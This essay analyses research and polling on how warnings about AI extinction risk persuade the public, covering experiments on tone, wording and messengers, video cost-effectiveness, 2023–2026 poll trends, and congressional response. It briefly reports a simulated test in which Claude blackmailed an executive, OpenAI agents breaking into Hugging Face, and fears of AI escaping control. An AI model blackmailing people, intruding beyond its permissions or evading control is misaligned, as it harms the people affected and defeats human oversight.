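In its first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. This is unlikely to be pure chance, because if the 28 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 80 times. When AI Impacts cut the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. It discovered this difference by accident.

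This is still a small result, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to the groups with and without counterarguments. The two groups took part in different rounds, and some people may have lowered their estimates for other reasons. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments are the most likely explanation, and they probably are, but a proper test would show both versions to randomly assigned groups at the same time.

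If the finding holds up, it matters more than any ranking of essays. Nearly all the other studies showed people only one side, but a voter who hears the extinction warning on the news will soon hear someone dismiss it. The modest gains in the table could shrink or disappear in an ordinary public debate.

The audience at the Harvard event became more worried even though it heard counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them, while the people in AI Impacts' first round saw objections with no reply. One reader of the AI Impacts report suggested following each counterargument with a response. The reader admitted that this might reverse the result again if people tend to side with whatever they read last, but hoped they would understand the argument better.

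Researchers could test whether an argument still persuades people who have also read an objection to it. They would give one group the argument, a second the argument and an objection, a third the argument, the objection and a reply, and a fourth a text on an unrelated subject. Each group would need several hundred people, and the researchers would have to survey them again some weeks later. The third group's results would be the most useful to campaigners, because they can choose how to answer an objection but can't stop their opponents from raising it.

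## Tone, wording and who is speaking

There is some evidence that the same argument for the extinction warning has different effects depending on how frightening it sounds. Speakers also have to decide whether to describe AI in human terms, and campaigners have to decide who should speak.

### Fear and hope

Johanna Roniger tested the effect of tone for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford and summarised the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that very powerful AI might cause a catastrophe if people misused it or it got out of control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one focused on promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. Roniger copied several questions from polls in 2023,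 so the levels of concern she found are probably out of date, but the differences between the groups may still hold.

People rated existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised ratings the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% gave the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 6 people compared with 27. The fearful article also cut the share giving the lowest rating to a third of the control group's share.

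Roniger thinks the fearful article raised people's ratings by frightening them but also lowered their ratings by seeming less credible. In this case fear had the larger effect. With a more lurid article, the loss of credibility might outweigh the effect of fear, especially among readers who already suspect campaigners of exaggerating.

Roniger also asked whether people would support a federal agency for AI like the one that approves medicines. All three groups of readers were more supportive than the control group. Support was highest among those who read the hopeful article rather than the fearful one, but the differences between the articles could easily be due to chance. People who felt more afraid still tended to support regulation more. Roniger suggests that the hopeful article made up for causing less fear by being more credible and by convincing readers that regulation would work.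 That makes sense, because someone who expects a disaster that rules can't prevent has little reason to want them.

The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. People who felt hopeful were less likely to support the pause, perhaps because they thought the problem was already being handled well. A campaigner who wants a pause may therefore need a more fearful tone than one who wants a regulator. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look up more information or start a conversation about the risks.

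The evidence for the two mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for the articles' effects, because Roniger could randomly assign articles but not feelings. Someone who already thought AI was dangerous might feel more afraid while reading and also rate the risk higher, even if the fear didn't cause the rating. A forum reader pointed out that with only one article for each tone, something other than tone could explain the results. Roniger had written all three herself to keep them comparable, but agreed that they differed in other ways. She also said she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and asked people to treat the results with caution.

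Roniger noticed that Republicans already saw more risk than other people but supported regulation less, so frightening them further might not help. Being specific might help, because conservatives in Engagious's 2026 focus groups distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but were more receptive to specific measures.

A speaker can also make a warning more vivid. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about identifiable victims increased it more than stories that gave statistics. It is harder to warn about extinction this way because the victims would be everyone. A speaker could describe what happens to one family, but would have to invent the details of an event that nobody has seen.

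### Describing AI in human terms

People who explain misalignment often talk about what an AI system "wants" or "believes". Critics object that such words give the public a false idea of how AI works. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, dislikes the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements, because it suggests that the chatbot perceives things. If such words make people more afraid of AI, campaigners may be causing some of that fear by misleading the public.

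*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Betty Li Hou and colleagues, tested this in the first half of 2026. The researchers chose three neutral articles about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and three about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. They wrote versions of each set with and without human-like language, making four packets of seven or eight pages each. In one article, "how they think and make the decisions they do" became "the mechanisms behind them".

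The researchers used a fifth packet, which they called "Doomsday", to test whether a single reading could change people's opinions at all. It contained unedited extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulated test in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive.

The researchers recruited 900 Americans without a background in computing and randomly assigned them to the packets. They excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 people. The table shows how these people's average answers on three subjects, given on five-point scales, changed after they read the packets.

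| Packet | People | How good AI is for society | How far testing can make AI safe | Agreement that people could lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
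| Doomsday | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

Human-like wording made little or no difference. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including who people blamed when AI caused harm and whether they expected AI to replace doctors. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

The Doomsday packet clearly changed two beliefs. Its readers thought less well of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated that their data on testing were about 37 times as likely if opinions had really changed as if they hadn't, and their data on the effect on society more than 147,000 times as likely. Readers of the other four packets became slightly more positive on both subjects, so the Doomsday readers ended up about half a point more negative than they did.

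The last column shows that even the Doomsday readers agreed less after the reading that people could lose control of AI, probably because the researchers used different statements before and after. The first set included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included the claim that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell least among the Doomsday readers, which suggests that the packet may have made them more worried than they would have been without it. But the researchers tested only the change within that group, and the result was inconclusive, so this is only weak evidence that reading about catastrophe makes people more likely to believe in a loss of control.

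Hou and colleagues conclude that what a text says may matter more than its style. Similarly, Engagious found that the claim that AI makes people dumber did badly in July, because users didn't think this was happening to them. In August, Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better.

Hou and colleagues caution that human-like language could still have an effect if people encounter it for years. Their four main packets were neutral explanations, and nobody appears to have tested an extinction warning with and without words like "wants" and "lies". For now, speakers have little reason to think either style is more persuasive, so they can use whichever describes the system more accurately.

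### Who gives the warning

Some listeners hear a company head's warning as an advertisement, so campaigners may do better with speakers who have nothing to sell. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that researchers with no corporate incentives were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before today's leading AI companies existed.

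No one appears to have published an experiment that gives all participants the same extinction warning but randomly tells them it came from a scientist, a company head, a former employee or a politician. Such an experiment could show how much the speaker's identity matters.

The closest published experiment is about AI and the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly gave 2,142 Americans a positive message, a negative message or none. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a news outlet. People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

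The positive message raised ratings by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from the news. The negative message lowered them by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The source therefore had almost no effect compared with the message itself. Of the many outcomes measured, the source clearly affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and that may have been due to chance.

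This result may not apply to the extinction warning. The scientist was presenting scientific findings and the news outlet was reporting them, so both messages relied on the authority of science. A company head and a former employee who resigned in protest differ much more in what they stand to gain. People may also pay more attention to the speaker when they can't judge the claim themselves, and a forecast about superintelligence is harder to judge than a claim about electricity use.

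In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, university AI researchers and international bodies were the most trusted for guidance on AI safety. One in five respondents trusted nobody, and among those very concerned about AI's long-term effects the figure was 30%. Some of the people most open to the warning may therefore be the least willing to take an expert's word for it. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party, so scientists may be less effective with one party's voters than with the other's.

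Other comparisons changed both the speaker and the message. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI. But the three statements were different, so voters may have preferred the first two for what they said. Engagious had a similar problem because it replaced the company heads' warnings in its script with an account of a real incident rather than the same warning from another speaker.

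A commenter on the LessWrong post *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* said their own research suggested that a leading AI professor on a trusted channel works best, so they wanted Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell to appear in the biggest media possible. This may be good advice, but the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* can't confirm it, because the news items differed in speaker, outlet, length and argument all at once.

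Some people think the speaker's background matters more than their job. One forum reader suspected that people decide what to think about AI partly by asking whether people like them are worried. Most of those giving the warning are "nerdy white men", so the reader wanted a more varied group. Researchers at Rethink Priorities doubted this explanation because their surveys had found that women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI, and more supportive of regulation and a pause. If people followed speakers like themselves, men should be more worried. This counts against the theory but doesn't refute it, since women might be more worried still if they heard the warning from other women. The researchers thought an experiment to test this would be fairly easy to run.

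Campaigners are already recruiting new speakers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips learned how to talk about the danger of rogue AI. *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes a permanent organisation for this kind of work, modelled on the British group Climate Outreach, which studies audiences and trains messengers those audiences trust.

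### What a minute of video costs

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out which video makers give donors the best value. They estimated how many minutes people had spent watching each channel and divided this by the cost of the videos, including the value of the makers' time. For channels that didn't supply their own figures, they usually assumed viewers watched a third of each video.

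Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, got roughly 31.6 million minutes of viewing for about $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. A single video by the channel AI in Context cost about $126,000. Rational Animations had the most views but had spent about $4.4 million and ranked eighth in value for money.

Abramovitch and Chen then weighted the minutes by how influential the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message and how much they agreed with that message. After this adjustment, good channels produced about 150 to 300 minutes per dollar. They estimated that a dollar spent on a Super Bowl advertisement or on promoting existing YouTube videos buys about 8 minutes, but that figure is unadjusted. Miles's unadjusted figure is 32 minutes, only four times as many. It rises to about 380 when multiplied by 12, the weight for his audience, so most of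 his apparent advantage over advertising comes from a judgement about how influential his viewers are.

The basic figures are also uncertain. One creator complained that Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated the viewing time of his short videos about tenfold and had counted $24,000 in costs when he had done only $8,000 worth of work under his grant. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch defended the $24,000 figure because he had counted unpaid time for everyone.

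The same creator thought the figures for podcasts were too high. Viewers of his own most popular podcasts watched 12% of an episode on average, rather than a third. For a two-hour episode with 10,000 views, that is 144,000 minutes instead of about 400,000. But YouTube figures leave out people who only listen. The host of *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast about AI, told Abramovitch that he got more engagement from audio.

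Even perfect viewing figures would not show whether anyone had changed their mind. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. By that measure, a video watched for a million minutes by people who already agree with it and do nothing more would score ten times as high as one watched for 100,000 minutes that leads 50 people to write to their representatives.

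Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, which matters more than a few hours of viewing. But they might have found the field without him. Nobody appears to have run a randomized trial to test whether watching these channels' videos changes what people do.

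## What moved the public, and whether belief leads to action

In a mid-September 2026 poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity one day. Years of warnings about extinction may have contributed to that concern. But YouGov, which has asked Americans an identically worded question about extinction since 2023, found no more concern in April 2026 than three years earlier. If opinion did shift, it probably shifted after April.

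### Why the headline figures don't make a trend

The headline poll figures on whether AI threatens humanity halved between October 2025 and June 2026, then almost tripled by the end of September. Belief can hardly have changed that much so quickly. The figures differ because the pollsters asked different questions. In October, 53% of American adults told YouGov, in a poll for Yahoo News, that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In June, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The figure was 63% in a September Public First poll for Politico. At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were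 concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, as the typical AI researcher did in 2023, would probably tell YouGov that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity. If Public First asked how big the risk is, she may well call a 5% chance of everyone dying moderate. If Quinnipiac asked whether she is concerned, she would say yes. The same belief would count as a no in the first poll and a yes in the other two. The word "concerned" is especially ambiguous, because people can be concerned about something they expect or about something they don't expect that would be terrible if it happened.

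Public First's 63% also includes many people who saw a moderate risk. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* lists all the answers: 17% were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one, 15% a very small one and 7% none, while 15% couldn't say. Politico's headline figure would have been 37% if it had counted only the top two answers.

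Some people who fear for human survival are worried about misuse rather than misalignment. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that, in a poll taken just after Politico's, most people worried that AI would act by itself to harm people, but even more worried about misuse.

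SmarterArticles writes that the warnings of early September "did move the numbers", and cites the Politico poll. That may be true, but without an earlier poll that used Public First's wording, nobody can tell whether 63% was a rise.

### The question YouGov kept asking

Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare, because most surveys only give a snapshot. One exception is YouGov's question about how concerned people are, if at all, by "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

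YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the first result, and YouGov asked the question again that November. MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024, YouGov (2025) gives two more, and YouGov (2026) gives the figures for last spring.

| When | People asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
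| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern fell by 10 points and then recovered. Two polls of about 1,100 people must differ by 5 or 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, so the fall and most of the recovery look real. The 2-point rise after June 2025 could easily be due to chance.

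Americans were about as worried at the end of those three years as at the start, although the period included the one-sentence statement of May 2023, *AI 2027*, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Advocates could answer that concern would have kept falling without their work. But most of the recovery came between March and June 2025, before the book was published. Although *AI 2027* came out that April, YouGov found that other worries about AI grew by a similar amount over the same months. The share of people very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and about dependence on technology from 45% to 50%. People seem to have become more negative about AI in general, which an argument about extinction wouldn't easily explain.

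Even this series isn't perfectly consistent, because the question's position changed. In April 2023 it was the last of three questions, as YouGov explained at the time. In April 2026 it followed many questions about AI, including one on a list of possible harms, which could have made people more worried.

Answers to other repeated survey questions shifted suddenly once, in 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In Britain, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), only 5% of people in 2016 picked robots or AI as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction. In 2023 that share jumped by 10 points.

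Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warning had been around for years by then, so they can't explain the timing. The release of ChatGPT or the open letters of spring 2023 could, but the letters came only a few months after the release, and these polls can't separate the two.

### What happened before the autumn polls

The first big event was OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most people in Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard about it.

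Insiders did much more to get people's attention in September. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September. The next day Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Three days later Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called on companies to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. Public First began its poll the next morning.

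The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll, finished on 20 September, in which 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing.

It is much less clear that the news changed what people thought of AI. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share saying AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives was 55% in March and 53% at the end of September. The larger change had come earlier. *More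 than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that the March figure was 11 points higher than in April 2025.

These questions are about everyday life and society, though, and someone can start to fear extinction while still finding AI useful in daily life. The best sign of a shift on extinction itself comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If liberals are three in ten adults, their change alone would add nearly 6 points to the national figure. Two polls three years apart can't show when liberals changed their minds, and some may have done so well before September 2026.

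Liberals may have become more worried than conservatives partly in reaction to President Trump, rather than to campaigns or incidents. On 11 September a reporter asked Trump whether he was concerned about extinction, and he said he wasn't. He later called such fears a hoax. Senator Bernie Sanders, meanwhile, wanted to ban superintelligence. A poll later that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), fits this explanation, with 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. But Public First's results were much less partisan, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of each group were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity.

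### Events, insiders and advocates

Insiders are an odd group to credit with persuading the public, because the public doesn't trust their industry. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans have no trust in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% have little, while 3% have a lot. Gallup (2026) reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has declined. Yet about half of respondents in Public First's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, and only 26% called the warnings marketing (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

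These answers are compatible. People often believe a warning from someone they don't trust if it seems to be against that person's interests, as when a tobacco executive admits that cigarettes kill. Distrust may even make the warning more frightening, because it means that people they distrust control a dangerous technology. Coxon had a further advantage, because he had given up his job and had no product left to sell. But Public First asked only about AI leaders, so we don't know how much people trusted Coxon himself.

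The incident and the insiders' statements probably reinforced each other. The Hugging Face attack had impressed Engagious's conservative listeners more than company heads' warnings did, but only after Engagious told them about it. The resignation and Amodei's essay made the danger front-page news, and anyone who then looked into it could read about a real case.

Years of advocacy are the hardest of the three to assess. YouGov's series suggests that advocates had little direct effect on the public before last spring, but they may have persuaded insiders. In 2016, when hardly any voters had heard of the kind of disaster Bostrom described, Amodei was already talking about it. If a few hundred researchers came to believe the warning then and repeated it to everyone in 2026, polls would show no change for a decade and then a jump that seemed to be caused by whoever spoke last. Polls of the public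 can't rule this out, because that would take a study of where the researchers got their ideas.

The timing is modest evidence that ChatGPT caused the 2023 jump and that the insiders caused any rise in September 2026, but better data could overturn this conclusion.

The simplest improvement would be for YouGov to ask its question every month, in the same position in the survey. A rise that began in July would point to the Hugging Face disclosure, and one that began on 9 September would point to Coxon and Hubinger. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would be better. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports on a panel of this kind, in which 1,241 Americans answered questions about AI in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Annenberg could ask them in the autumn about extinction and which news they had heard, but this would measure a change in their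 views only if an earlier round had also included the extinction question.

Suppose that concern rose from 45% to 57% among panel members who had heard of Coxon's resignation, and from 40% to 46% among those who hadn't. Something other than the resignation would then probably explain six of the 12 points. The resignation might explain the other six, but people who follow the news could also have been growing more worried anyway.

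Only an experiment could properly test whether advocacy works. A campaign group could choose 40 similar towns, run its advertisements in a random 20, and poll all 40 before and afterwards. It could also ask the local members of Congress how many letters they received, to see whether anyone had acted.

### Believing it without voting on it

In the poll for The Argument, which Jain directed at the start of June 2026, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and included AI. That is roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely, compared with one in 17 of all voters. Thinking extinction likely therefore made almost no difference to whether a voter named AI as a top-two issue.

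Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see it affect their own lives. Voters in the same poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has gone furthest. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 once it happened. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter to voters in the same way.

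Few people felt strongly about extinction in YouGov's April poll, either. Only 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 45% about AI replacing jobs and 63% about deepfakes.

SmarterArticles also cites Gallup's March 2026 list of national worries, which healthcare topped, but this evidence is weaker. Respondents couldn't choose AI because it wasn't one of the 16 categories Gallup offered, yet the essay treats its absence as a sign that Americans don't think of AI when asked what troubles them.

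The Argument's poll took place before the Hugging Face disclosure, so events in September may have raised the 6% by the midterm elections on 3 November. No later poll appears to repeat the question. Voters who did care about extinction would also have had trouble knowing what to do about it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either party was better at handling the subject. On election day, local ballots covered data centres but not superintelligence.

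### Worried people still use chatbots

In the October 2025 poll for Yahoo, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Use seems to be growing. The share of Americans who told YouGov that they used AI tools at least weekly rose from about 32% in June 2025 to 37% in April 2026. SmarterArticles finds it revealing that someone can read that AI might kill everyone and then, within the hour, ask a chatbot to draft an email.

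Continuing to use chatbots probably doesn't reveal much about whether someone fears extinction from AI. The warning is about systems more capable than today's, and one person giving up chatbots does nothing to stop a company from building them. People who worry about the climate still take flights. Familiarity with the technology doesn't seem to remove the fear either. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone. Hubinger is the extreme case, because he fears extinction but works at an AI company, where he tries to make it less likely.

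The essay's larger complaint is that "nothing happened" after the September warnings. Its main evidence is PauseAI's small London march, but that took place more than six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people reacted to him. The essay also appeared only five weeks after his resignation, which isn't long for a mass movement to organise.

Powerlessness is probably a better explanation than indifference. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times report, mentioned *The Terminator* and then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Someone like him believes at least part of the warning. Persuading him further would be hard, and it wouldn't give him a way to act.

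### What Congress did with the polls

Politicians responded to a limited extent. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September, before Coxon's resignation, and unveiled it on 23 September as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems, with penalties like those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. On 15 September Sanders spoke at a forum in Washington with Steve Bannon and accused Congress of having been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, as Common Dreams reports. The House was in recess until November, and the bill had not become law by early December.

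The bill asks for more than many voters want, so its failure so far doesn't prove that legislators are ignoring them. Public First found that 48% supported a pause and 31% preferred to carry on. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 47% preferred to slow down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News also found that people wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

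The gap is harder to excuse for milder rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In April, months before the dramatic events, 75% told YouGov they wanted more regulation of AI. Legislators can safely disappoint a majority that large if very few of its members will vote on the issue, and in June only about 6% of voters ranked AI high enough to vote on it.

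### Two weeks of food and water

A few believers have acted, mostly in private. Coxon told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at property in the countryside. Battinews (2026) reports that in November Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, wrote a Thanksgiving letter to family and posted it on X. Jurkovic warned that without strict global rules AI could become smarter than people and escape their control as early as 2027, and could cause a bigger crisis than the coronavirus. Jurkovic asked the family to keep two weeks of food and water at home, and cash in case online banking stopped working.

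The letter does several things that campaigners recommend. Jurkovic was writing to relatives, who had good reason to think the fear was sincere, and gave them something they could do that weekend. The letter also mentions warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so the family didn't have to rely on Jurkovic's judgment alone.

But the advice fits a smaller disaster than the one in the extinction warning. Cash and tinned food are sensible things to have anyway, and would help a family through a cyberattack on the banks or the power grid, but they would be no use against an AI that had taken control from humanity. For that, Jurkovic called for international rules. Readers who stock up may feel that they have dealt with the problem, or may be more inclined to write to a politician because the danger now seems real. Nobody appears to have checked which reaction is more common.

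The letter also names a year. Some American households stored food and cash in December 1999 for much the same reasons, and most of them never needed the supplies. If the banks are still working at the end of 2027, Jurkovic's relatives may remember the letter as a false alarm, as many people remember Y2K, whether or not the danger was real.
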